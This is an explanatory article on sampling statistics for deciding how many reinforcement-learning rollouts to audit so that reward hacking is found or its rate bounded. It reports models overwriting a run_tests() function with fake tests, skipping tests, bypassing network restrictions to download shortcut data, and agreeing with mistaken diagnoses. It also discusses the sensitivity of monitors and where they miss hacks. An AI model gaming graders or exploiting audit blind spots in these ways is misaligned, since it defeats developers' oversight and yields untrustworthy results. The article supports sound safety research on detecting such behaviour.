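# How much of a training run must be monitored to catch reward hacking

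## Reward hacking and why only part of a training run gets checked

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, to improve skills such as programming and mathematics. Reward hacking occurs when the model finds a way to score well without doing the task the developer intended. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that the documentation published with recent leading models reports reward hacking in those models, so the problem is not confined to laboratory demonstrations.

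Even a small academic training run produces tens of thousands of attempts, far more than anyone will read closely. The number a developer needs to check depends on the purpose of the check and on how training uses scores to update the model.

### From prompt to update

At each step of training, the software draws a batch of prompts, each stating a task, and the model attempts them. A rollout is one complete attempt, including any reasoning and actions. An automatic check gives each rollout a reward. For a programming task, the check typically runs the code against tests and takes little compute. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of check a weak verifier, because a rollout can pass it without solving the task. An environment is a family of tasks that share a setting and a grader.

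In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) train Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems. A rollout earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes the tests, for a total of 3.5. Each step uses 16 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, or 256 rollouts, and a run lasts 400 steps.

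The algorithm in these experiments is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It does not use the raw reward directly. It compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt, which together form a group, and computes an advantage:

A = (r − m) / σ

Here r is the rollout's reward, m is the mean reward in its group, and σ is the group's standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage A more probable and those with a negative one less probable, roughly in proportion to the size of A.

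Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 passes and the other 15 compile but fail. The mean reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the passing rollout gets an advantage of 3.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. If all 16 pass, or all 16 fail in the same way, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. A rollout's advantage therefore depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group, and those rewards come only from the weak verifier.

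### A coding model that supplies its own tests

*Steering RL Training*, a post from December 2025, describes in detail a deliberate loophole in the same LeetCode environment. The grader evaluates each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), which contains the test cases. The prompt mentions the function's name but gives no hint that the model could replace it. If the model's answer defines its own run_tests(), that definition overwrites the real one, and the grader runs the model's version.

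The post counts a rollout as a hack if it passes its own run_tests() but fails the real tests. Rollouts that overwrite the function but also solve the problem don't count, since they did the intended task. Some of the replacement functions the trained model wrote return without testing anything. Others print the test values instead of comparing them, check only the easy examples from the problem statement, or contain wrong expected answers that match the model's wrong solution.

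Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack on only 0.09% of attempts. In every observed run without a countermeasure, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training at step 200, the models hacked on about 79% of evaluation problems, and on another 14% they gave a correct answer but still overwrote the tests. The evaluation used other names for the test function, so the models had not merely memorised the string "run_tests".

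Hacking takes over so quickly because, under the rewards in the table, a working hack earns more than an honest attempt does on average. Wong and colleagues put the model's solve rate at about 35% around the time hacking breaks out. If every attempt compiles, an honest attempt then earns 1.55 on average, while a working hack always earns 3.5. On a problem too hard for the model, a single hack may be the only rollout in its group that passes, and it then receives the full advantage of 3.75.

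Reward hacking doesn't look like a problem on a chart of average reward. Suppose that 35% of rollouts pass at one point in training, all of them honestly, and that later 80% pass but three quarters of the passes are hacks. Average reward has risen from 1.55 to 2.9, while the share of problems the model really solves has fallen from 35% to 20%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the general condition in a simplified model of training with a fixed verifier: reward rises while correctness falls when more correctness is lost because accepted answers shift towards hacks than is gained because the verifier accepts more answers. The paper also proves that no analysis of the training record alone can reveal the hacks, so detecting them requires some information from outside the record.

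Reward hacking does not always involve code. Wong and colleagues built a medical chat environment where a model can earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and a biography-writing environment where it can earn reward for detail by inventing facts. Checking a biography properly requires verifying each fact separately, which is much slower than running a test suite.

### What a check costs

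The weak verifier runs on every rollout because training cannot proceed without a reward. More thorough checks add expense, and the amount varies greatly.

Moya and colleagues define an audit as a check that reveals whether an accepted response is actually correct. Depending on the task, that could mean running a fuller set of tests or having an expert read the whole rollout. Li and colleagues assume that a strong verifier is usually available but costs too much to run on every rollout. They reduce the cost by auditing only rollouts that pass the weak verifier, since a rollout that fails it has not obtained the reward for passing.

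A monitor is an automated tool that flags suspected hacks, and it can be wrong. Some monitors are language models instructed to look for cheating (LLM judges). Others are probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, or simple keyword detectors.

*Steering RL Training* reports that a run with the extra machinery for probes took about 3.5 hours on five GPUs and cost about $60. The run produced 51,200 rollouts (200 steps of 256), so each cost roughly a tenth of a cent, including the training itself. If a person paid $60 an hour needs five minutes to audit a rollout, one audit costs $5, as much as producing more than 4,000 rollouts. Auditing the entire run would take over 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The five minutes is an invented figure, and probably too low for agents that edit whole code repositories.

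Monitors are much cheaper than human reviewers, but their costs still add up. The same training took about three hours on four GPUs without probes, and adding them increased GPU time by nearly half, though the researchers thought a better implementation would reduce this considerably. To save money and time, they used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as their LLM judge, turned its reasoning off and sampled it only once per rollout. Its accuracy fell to around 50% during training. In the later study, Wong and colleagues mostly used a judge with 235 billion parameters to monitor a model with four billion.

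Even if a monitor reads every rollout, someone still has to choose what to do with the flags. Wong and colleagues set their monitors' thresholds so that about 5% of innocent validation examples would trigger a flag. At that rate, a run of 102,400 rollouts with hardly any hacks would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Auditing each one for five minutes would take more than 400 hours.

Large developers face the same problem with more at stake. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of internal monitoring that run from activation probes through a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation to a human response. This order makes sense if each layer takes more resources per case than the one before it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement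 learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. Most training had resumed by publication, but some environments were still waiting for manual review, evidently because human attention was scarce.

Audits are mostly not scarce in the published experiments on limited auditing. In the LeetCode environment, an audit means running the problem's real tests, and Li and colleagues ran them on every training rollout to measure the hack rate. Their audit budget limits only how many verdicts the training algorithm may use. This makes the results easy to measure, but an audit by an expert would also be slower and would sometimes be wrong.

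### Three meanings of "catch"

A developer who wants to catch reward hacking might have any of three goals, and a monitoring plan that is more than enough for one can be useless for another.

The least demanding goal of monitoring is to discover that hacking occurs at all. A single confirmed hack is enough, and the developer can then repair the environment. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During training, a frontier model at OpenAI found two general tricks, one that ended the program before all the tests had run and one that raised an exception to skip them. Both spread to nearly every training environment, and the hacking rate fell sharply once the team patched the bugs responsible. Researchers noticed the first trick at the same time as the automated monitor did, and Baker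 and colleagues remark that hacks this widespread will show up even in a small number of samples. Other hacks worked only on particular problems, such as recovering the reference solution from compiled files that someone had forgotten to delete, and a small random sample could easily miss them.

Bounding the rate is harder. The developer has to show, with a given confidence, that hacks make up no more than some share of the rollouts. Finding no hacks in a sample supports that claim only if the sample was large enough and fairly drawn. The share chosen is the tolerable rate, the highest hack rate the developer is willing to leave undiscovered, and it has to suit the length of the run. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, argues that a run is unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the hack rate is tiny compared with the number of completions in the run. A rate of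 0.09% is not tiny by that standard, since over 51,200 rollouts it comes to about 46 hacks and attempted hacks, or roughly one every four steps, even if the model never gets better at hacking.

The third aim is to keep training from reinforcing hacks. This requires intervening in the training, for instance by replacing a hack's reward with a penalty or dropping the rollout from the update. An audit can correct only the reward of the rollout it examines. If a developer audits a random tenth of the rollouts, about nine tenths of the hacks keep their full reward, and experiments are needed to show whether the penalties on the rest can outweigh that. For discovery, an auditor can read saved rollouts the next morning, but to change an update, the audit must finish before the update happens, or the run has to wait. The runs in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours for 200 steps, or just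 under a minute per step.

Success at the second aim does not guarantee success at the third. Before training, Qwen3-4B would have met a developer's tolerable rate of 0.1%, but after a hundred steps it was hacking routinely.

### Notation

Most of the calculations use only five symbols. The example values are for a 1% sample from one of the 200-step LeetCode runs, under the artificial assumption that the hack rate stays at its starting level.

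| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of rollouts in the batch, environment or run under discussion | 51,200 |
| n | number of those rollouts that someone or something checks | 512 |
| f = n/N | monitoring fraction | 1% |
| p | hack rate, the share of the N rollouts that are hacks | 0.09% |
| s | sensitivity, the probability that a check flags a rollout that is in fact a hack | 0.9 |

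The fraction f can refer to rollouts that a monitor reads or to rollouts that are audited. The two differ so much in cost that a percentage means little unless it specifies which one it measures. For an audit, s is 1 unless stated otherwise.

Sensitivity also differs from accuracy, which counts false alarms as errors too. The Haiku judge was right only about half the time during training, yet it flagged roughly 85–95% of the hacks. Sensitivity depends on what the monitor can see. In Baker and colleagues' test on the two widespread tricks, a monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the hacks, while one that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60%.

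If the developer picks the n rollouts at random, they contain n × p hacks on average, and the check flags n × p × s of them. With the values in the table, the whole run contains about 46 hacks, and the sample contains 0.46 on average, of which the check flags 0.41. At the 79% rate the models reached after training, a sample of the same size would contain about 400 hacks.

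## How many rollouts bound the rate of reward hacking

At Qwen3-4B's starting hack rate, a developer who audits a random 512 rollouts from a run will often find no hack. Plant inspectors and surgeons have long had to ask what such an empty sample is worth. Their arithmetic carries over to rollouts if the developer picks them at random and every audit gives the right verdict. (Monitors that miss hacks call for larger samples, which a later section works out.)

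### Samples that contain no hack

If a share p of the rollouts are hacks, a rollout drawn at random is not a hack with probability 1 − p. The probability that n draws all miss is

P(no hack in the sample) = (1 − p)^n

At a hacking rate of 0.09%, the probability that a sample of 512 rollouts contains no hacks is 0.63, even though the full run contains about 46.

To fix n beforehand, the developer chooses a tolerable rate p and a risk α, usually 5%, of seeing nothing when the real rate is that high. Setting (1 − p)^n ≤ α and taking logarithms gives

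n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

With p at 1% and α at 5%, the division is −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, which rounds up to 299 rollouts.

| Tolerable rate | Rollouts to audit, 95% confidence | Rollouts to audit, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Making the tolerable rate ten times lower requires ten times as many audits, while moving from 95% to 99% confidence requires only about 50% more. Many of the same numbers appear in *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), published under the International Plant Protection Convention, a treaty under which countries inspect traded plants for pests. There, the numbers apply to infested fruit or stems instead of hacks.

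Catching a common fault takes very few audits. Li and colleagues started training from models that already hacked on about a quarter of rollouts, so auditing 11 random rollouts would have had a 95% chance of finding a hack. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a different kind of fault, in which 8% of training environments exposed the model's private reasoning to the reward calculation. The post argues that auditing 100 random samples of what the reward function received would probably have caught it. If every environment was equally likely to supply each sample, 36 would have been enough for 95% confidence. The post adds that the person reading the samples has to know that exposed reasoning is a fault, which the calculation does not account for.

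The formula requires the developer to draw rollouts with a random number generator, giving every rollout an equal chance. IPPC warns that a haphazard choice often looks random to the inspector who makes it, and says that no statistical inference can be drawn from such a choice. The model doesn't have to hack independently from one rollout to the next. All 46 hacks could be answers to the same few prompts and the result would hardly change, because the randomness comes from the developer's draw.

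### The rule of three

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3. A sample of n rollouts with no reward hacking therefore puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the rate, at 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. At n = 30 it gives 10%, where the exact bound is 9.5%. For the 512 rollouts, the rule gives 0.59% and the exact formula 0.58%, more than six times the actual starting rate.

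Other confidence levels change only the numerator, to 4.6 for 99% and 2.3 for 90%. The 90% version appears in *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service that estimates how many records in a collection match a description. When a sample of n records contains no match, the service reports "fewer than" 2.303/n (never lower than 1%) instead of zero, because finding no match in a sample doesn't prove that the collection has none. A training report could likewise say "no hacks in 299 audited rollouts, so fewer than 1% at 95% confidence", which is much more useful than "no hacks found".

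But a low hack rate doesn't guarantee a sample with no hacks. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) analyzes a rule for concluding that a rate is below 1% after 299 consecutive draws without an event. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that all 299 draws are free of events. For that chance to be 95%, the true rate has to be about 0.017%, or one sixtieth of the limit. Developers who plan on finding zero hacks can expect to find some fairly often, even in environments that meet their standard.

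### Samples that contain a few hacks

Suppose the audits turn up x hacks. The upper bound is then the rate at which x or fewer hacks would turn up with probability exactly α:

Σ (i = 0 to x) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = α

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i rollouts out of n. When x = 0, the sum reduces to (1 − p)^n, which gives the answer already derived. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson bound. They describe it as exact because it uses the binomial probabilities directly. Simpler methods approximate them with a normal distribution, which fits badly when the counts are close to zero.

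At 95% confidence and for large n, where n is the number of audited rollouts, the upper bound on the reward hacking rate is about 3.0/n with no hacks found, 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two. For 300 audited rollouts, the exact values are 0.99%, 1.57% and 2.08%. One hack among 300 is an observed rate of 0.33%, but the developer can rule out only rates above 1.57%. That hack is enough for a developer who only wanted to find out whether reward hacking occurs, but the sample doesn't show that the rate is below 1%. The accept-or-stop rules in the next section cover whether to stop the run, audit more or carry on.

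Statistical software usually returns a two-sided interval, which assigns half of the 5% to a lower limit. This raises the upper limits to about 3.7/n, 5.6/n and 7.2/n, so two teams with identical audits can correctly report different bounds.

An audit may also find some kinds of hack and not others, for example a few overwritten test functions but no deleted tests or copied reference solutions. The 3/n bound still holds for any one absent kind named in advance, but a bound that covers every absent kind at once has to be looser. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives the standard correction for M possible kinds, ln(M/α)/n, and describes it as simple and robust but conservative. With ten kinds and 95% confidence, the bound is 5.3/n, so getting it down to 1% takes about 530 audited rollouts, compared with 299 for one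 kind.

### What the 95% refers to

IPPC defines confidence as the share of consignments exceeding the limit that an inspection plan detects. A 95% plan detects 95 out of 100 such consignments on average. This percentage is not the probability that a consignment is within the limit once it has passed inspection.

An invented case shows how much those two numbers can differ. A developer audits 299 rollouts in each of 1,000 environments, of which 900 have a hack rate of exactly 1% and 100 have none. About 45 of the bad environments show no hacks and pass, along with all 100 clean ones, so 31% of the environments that passed have the 1% rate. If instead 100 environments are bad and 900 are clean, that share falls to about half a percent. The audit result and the bound for each environment that passed are the same in both cases.

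To get from a bound to a probability, the developer must therefore supply a prior, a judgement of how likely the various hack rates were before the audit. The result depends heavily on the prior, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. They consider a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. A prior centred on the old agent's risk lowers that limit to 0.11%. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different limits here, and some push the limit arbitrarily close to zero. A developer who has watched earlier models find loopholes in similar environments has good reason to start from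 a more pessimistic prior than the one used for the contrast agent.

The upper bound is also unsafe to use as an estimate in other calculations. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their own best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%, so the seemingly cautious bound understated her risk by a factor of about three. A developer who uses the upper bound as a monitor's false-alarm rate when deciding how seriously to treat a flag could make the same mistake.

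The bound also covers only the rollouts that could have been sampled. If 299 rollouts sampled from across a 200-step LeetCode run contain no hacks, the bound of 1% applies to the average rate over all 51,200 rollouts. One percent is 512 rollouts, or two steps' worth. A run could therefore stay just within the bound even if every rollout in its last two steps were a hack, and the developer keeps the model those steps produce. The calculation also assumes a single sample whose size was fixed beforehand. IPPC calls it unacceptable to sample again in the hope of a different result, and repeated checks during training need a separate correction.

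### Why the number matters more than the fraction

The size of the run, N, appears nowhere in (1 − p)^n. For any large run, 299 clean audits support the same statement, whether they make up a tenth of the rollouts or a ten-thousandth. N matters only because a developer never audits the same rollout twice, so each clean audit leaves fewer places where the hacks could be. The hypergeometric distribution takes this into account. If K of the N rollouts are hacks,

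P(no hack in the sample) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

The numerator counts the samples that avoid all K hacks, and the denominator counts all possible samples. The result is always a little below (1 − p)^n for n above one, so the simpler formula is conservative. The IPPC accepts the simpler formula when the sample is under 5% of the lot.

| Rollouts (N) | Hacks at a 1% rate (K) | Audits to exclude that rate (n) | Fraction audited |
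|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 162 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 51,200 | 512 | 298 | 0.58% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 | 0.03% |

The top row is one training batch. One percent of 256 is 2.56, but hacks come in whole numbers, so the smallest count that reaches 1% is three. After n audits, 256 − n rollouts remain unread, and the chance that all three hacks are among them is

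(256 − n)(255 − n)(254 − n) / (256 × 255 × 254)

With 161 audits this is 5.01%, and with 162 it is 4.85%. At this scale, rounding affects how many audits are needed. IPPC rounds the number of infested units down in its tables. If the developer did the same, it would have to exclude two hacks, which takes 199 audits.

A claim about every step therefore requires far more audits than a claim about the whole run. At 162 audits per batch, 200 steps require 32,400 audits, compared with 298 for the run as a whole. A developer who reports having "audited 1%" tells readers little without also specifying which set of rollouts the bound covers.

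Fixed percentages also spread effort badly. IPPC compares a 2% sample with a calculated sample size for detecting a 10% infestation. In a lot of 100, the 2% sample is two units and has a 19% chance of detection, while in a lot of 3,000 it is 60 units and has a 99.8% chance. About 28 units give a 95% chance in nearly all of the lots compared. The same happens if a developer audits 1% of the rollouts in each environment. An environment with 500 rollouts gets five audits, and if all five are clean, they rule out only hacking rates of 45% or more. An environment with 100,000 rollouts gets 1,000 audits, which lower that bound to 0.3% if all are clean.

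### When a few hacks are too many

A rate can be the wrong thing to limit, because the same rate allows more hacks in a longer run. A limit of 0.01% allows five hacks in a run of 51,200 rollouts and 100 in a run of a million. IPPC describes the same problem with imports, where a constant percentage lets more infested units through in larger consignments. It suggests setting the tolerance as a number of units per consignment when that number matters.

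For counts, the fraction comes back. If each rollout has a chance f of being audited, each hack escapes with probability 1 − f, and the chance of catching at least one of K hacks is about

1 − (1 − f)^K

This is the earlier formula with f in place of p and K in place of n, so it gives the same numbers. Monitoring 1% of the run gives a 95% chance of catching at least one hack if the run contains 299 of them. At 5%, 59 hacks are enough.

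| Hacks in the run (K) | Fraction to audit for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The row for three hacks applies to the batch of 256, where a 1% rate means about three hacks. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of three hacks, the developer has to audit 63% of the rollouts, whatever the size of the run. In a run of a million, a 1% rate means 10,000 hacks, so auditing even a very small fraction of the run will probably find one. At Qwen3-4B's starting rate, 46 hacks are expected, and a 95% chance of finding one requires auditing 6.3% of the run, or about 3,200 rollouts. If a run contains only one hack, the developer has to audit 95% of it for the same chance, and no other method of random sampling can reduce that.

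### Rare and severe hacks

Some hacks matter even if they happen once in ten thousand rollouts. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of what Anthropic published about its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model sometimes got around network restrictions in its training environment and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. Attempts appeared in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. A random sample of 299 episodes would have a 3% chance of containing a successful case. Raising that chance to 95% would mean auditing 29,956 episodes, which takes around 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Anthropic used summarising software to go through several hundred thousand transcripts.

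Random sampling does badly here because it gives every rollout the same chance, so nearly all the effort goes into rollouts with nothing wrong in them. How much harm a hack does has no effect on its chance of selection. As the harm grows, the rate a developer can tolerate falls, and the sample grows in proportion. For one severe hack per million rollouts, the rule of three asks for three million audits, three times as many as a run of a million contains. (The exact answer for that run is 950,000.)

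The same arithmetic applies to testing self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it matches a rate of 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. That distance is three divided by the rate. The figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report in which Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries to demonstrate safety.

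Measuring a rare rate takes even more samples than ruling it out. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) say in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably estimating the rate of a one-in-100,000 event takes around a million samples, enough to see it about ten times. Their method needs fewer because it steers the generation. It pauses a set of partly written responses at intervals, groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, then copies those more likely to end in it and thins out the rest. Each response has a weight for the amount of probability it represents. These weights keep the final estimate unbiased even if the grouping is poor, though a poor grouping makes the estimate noisier.

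Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. For each prompt in a test set, they measure the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be tiny without being zero. They then fit a line to the ten highest scores on a logarithmic scale and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. When they forecast from 900 samples to 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse tests. They warn that the forecast is sensitive to which prompts are in the test set, because each line is fitted to only ten points.

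Both methods estimate how often a fixed model would do something if it ran many more times. That could help a developer judge whether a checkpoint is likely to produce a severe hack in the next stretch of training. Neither method can find a hack that has already happened in one saved rollout among a million, and the model that produced it has changed with every update since.

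## Inspection plans from factories and financial audits

A developer who audits 500 random rollouts and finds two hacks can bound the hack rate at about 1.3%, but that bound doesn't determine whether to continue training. Engineers in the Bell telephone system faced the same difficulty with manufactured parts in the 1920s and dealt with it by fixing the decision rule before anyone looked at the sample. Dodge and Romig (1929) described this approach, now called acceptance sampling, in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*.

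### Passing or failing a batch of rollouts

An inspector starts with a lot, a collection of items that will pass or fail together, and checks a random sample of n items from it. If the sample contains no more than c defects, where c is the acceptance number, the lot passes. Otherwise, the inspector checks the rest of the lot. For a training run, the lot could be the 12,800 rollouts from 50 steps of a LeetCode run, with hacks as the defects.

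The lot passes with the probability that the sample contains c or fewer hacks, which is the binomial sum behind the Clopper–Pearson bound. When the hack rate p is small, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answer with less work:

P(pass) ≈ e^(−np) × Σ (i = 0 to c) (np)^i / i!

Take n = 500 and c = 2. At a hack rate of 1%, the sample contains five hacks on average, and the lot passes with probability e^(−5) × (1 + 5 + 12.5), or 12.5%. (The exact binomial figure is 12.3%.)

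| Hack rate in the lot | Average number of hacks in the sample | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 98.6% |
| 0.2% | 1 | 92% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 54% |
| 1% | 5 | 12.5% |
| 2% | 10 | 0.3% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how the plan performs at every hack rate, including rates such as 0.5%, where it is hardly better than a coin toss.

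Inspectors read two risks off the curve. The producer's risk is the chance that a lot of normal quality fails, which is 1.4% here if the normal hack rate is 0.1%. The consumer's risk is the chance that a lot at the tolerable rate passes, which is 12.5% if the developer tolerates 1%. In a factory, different companies may bear these risks, but a developer bears both, doing needless audits in the first case and training on undiscovered hacks in the second. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, settled on a consumer's risk of 10%, which they had found most useful in practice. With c = 2 and a tolerable rate of 1%, a 10% risk requires 531 audits and a 5% risk requires 628.

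Letting a lot pass with some hacks in it reduces how often a developer has to audit a whole lot unnecessarily. With c = 0, a developer needs only 299 audits for the same 5% risk, but lots with an acceptable hack rate then fail often, and the developer must audit the rest of each lot that fails. The next table compares plans for a lot of 12,800 rollouts. Every plan has a 5% chance of passing a lot with a 1% hack rate, and the last two columns assume an actual rate of 0.1%.

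| Hacks allowed (c) | Rollouts sampled (n) | Chance that the lot fails | Average audits per lot, including full audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% | about 3,500 |
| 1 | 473 | 8% | about 1,500 |
| 2 | 628 | 2.6% | about 940 |
| 3 | 773 | 0.8% | about 870 |
| 4 | 913 | 0.3% | about 940 |

Dodge and Romig chose c, the number of defects allowed in the sample, to minimise the average total inspection at normal quality. In one of their examples, with lots of 1,000 pieces, the plan with the smallest sample required the most inspection. It allowed no defects and used a sample of 75, but averaged 340 inspections per lot. Allowing two defects raised the sample to 170 and reduced the average to 205 inspections.

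They also published plans with a second sample. Inspectors pass the lot if the first sample is clearly good, inspect the whole lot if it is clearly bad, and otherwise draw a second sample before deciding. Over the range they found most useful, this generally reduced inspection by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as half. The rules fix the size and limits of the second sample in advance, so this differs from drawing again in the hope of a better result.

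### How auditors use a tolerable rate

Financial auditors use the same arithmetic to test a company's internal controls. A control might be a rule that a manager must approve each payment, and a payment without approval is a deviation. Auditors call this attribute sampling, because each item either has the attribute or lacks it. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling for auditors of companies listed in the United States, lists three quantities for the auditor to consider when choosing a sample size: the tolerable rate of deviations, the likely rate, and the acceptable risk of relying too heavily on the control.

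The standard gives an example with a tolerable rate of 5%. If a sample of 60 items contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. This agrees with the zero-hit formula, since 0.95^60 is 4.6%. If the sample contains two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk is unacceptably high, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%. The calculation supports this too, because a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer deviations 42% of the time if the true rate were exactly 5%.

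The likely rate matters because an auditor who expects to find a deviation should plan for it. Allowing one deviation at the same tolerable rate and a 5% risk requires a sample of 93 items. Auditors use discovery sampling when they expect no deviations but want to find at least one example of something serious, such as fraud. This is a plan with c = 0, so a developer looking for hacks at a rate of 1% would again need 299 rollouts.

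The same example applies to rollouts. If 60 random audits find no hacks, they support the claim that the hack rate is below 5%, but in a run of 51,200 rollouts, a 5% rate would mean 2,560 hacks. Auditors can accept such a loose limit partly because a payment without an approval may still be correct, and partly because they have other evidence about the same accounts. A hack, by contrast, has already received a reward it should not have. PCAOB cautions auditors that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, and developers have as much reason not to copy the auditors' figures of 5% and 10%.

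Some of the standard's advice on handling samples is more useful to developers. An auditor who cannot examine a selected item ordinarily counts it as a deviation. Under that rule, if two of 60 selected rollouts had missing logs, the developer would count both as hacks, and the sample would fail. The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider the cause of each deviation, since an irregularity calls for a broader response than a careless error. Likewise, a rollout in which the model replaced the test function deserves more attention than one that passed because a test case was wrong, though each counts as one deviation.

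### Lots and rejection during training

Dodge and Romig advised inspectors to form lots from items made under the same essential conditions. If production was continuous, a lot could be an hour's or a day's output. On a strict reading, a lot in reinforcement learning could contain only one batch, because the model changes after every update. Each environment would also need its own lots, since a loophole in one grader may not exist in another.

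Real audits cover more mixed material. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes checking training traces every one to three days, with each round covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions from 147 environments. The team ran automated searches of the session records for signs of trouble, such as attempts to read the grader's files. They also rebuilt the finished work from the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment and checked what it did, which comes to as many as 441 close examinations per round. Choosing top scorers is a sensible way to find hacks, but it gives no bound on their rate, because the other sessions had no chance of selection.

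Treating a whole round like this as one lot would be risky. Suppose each environment supplies the same number of rollouts, and the model hacks every time in one of the 147 environments and never in the others. The overall hack rate is then 0.68%, and the plan with n = 500 and c = 2 passes the lot about a third of the time.

Rejection also has to mean something different in training. A factory can hold a failed lot in a warehouse while inspectors sort it. A developer can do something similar only before the update, by pausing the run while someone audits the rest of the batch and corrects the rewards, or by having the software discard the suspect rollouts. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) discards rollouts for a different fault, a mismatch between their tokens and those the training software would have chosen. It discards an entire group if fewer than 90% of the group's tested tokens match, or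 if any single rollout in it falls below 50%. A further check on suspicious tokens can change a rollout's reward, but it runs after the update, so it affects only the payment for the rollouts.

If the developer rejected a lot of 50 steps from the LeetCode run after the model had been updated on them, they would have to restore the model saved before those steps, repair the environment and train again. Inspecting lots of this size is therefore more useful for deciding whether an environment is fit for use than for keeping individual hacks out of training.

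### Limiting the hacks that reach the update

Now suppose that a larger run uses 12,800 rollouts for a single update and waits for the audit each time. The developer removes every hack the audit finds and audits the whole batch if it fails. Hacks then reach the update only from the unaudited part of batches that pass, so their average rate is

outgoing rate = p × P(pass) × (1 − n/N)

Like Dodge and Romig's tables, this formula assumes that inspection never overlooks a defect. With n = 500 and c = 2, the audit lowers a hack rate of 0.1% only to 0.095%. It lowers a rate of 2% to 0.005%, because nearly every such batch fails and gets a full audit. The rate after the audit peaks at 0.26%, the average outgoing quality limit, when the model hacks at a rate of about 0.45%. If the hack rate holds steady from batch to batch, the long-run average rate of hacks in the updates stays at or below 0.26%,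 however often the model hacks.

This guarantee requires a lot of auditing. At a hack rate of 1%, the developer audits 88% of all rollouts on average and gets an outgoing rate of 0.12%, less than half the limit. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, criticised Dodge and Romig's scheme for this inefficiency, because if the limit is tolerable, the extra inspection improves quality more than required.

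An average is also a poor guide to any one update. A batch with a 1% hack rate contains 128 hacks, and if it passes inspection, at least 126 of them remain. Dodge and Romig recommended plans based on the average where lots are mixed in a common storeroom, and plans based on the consumer's risk where each lot matters separately. Training resembles the storeroom case because rollouts from many batches all shape one model. But a developer deciding whether one environment is safe to use needs a limit for that environment.

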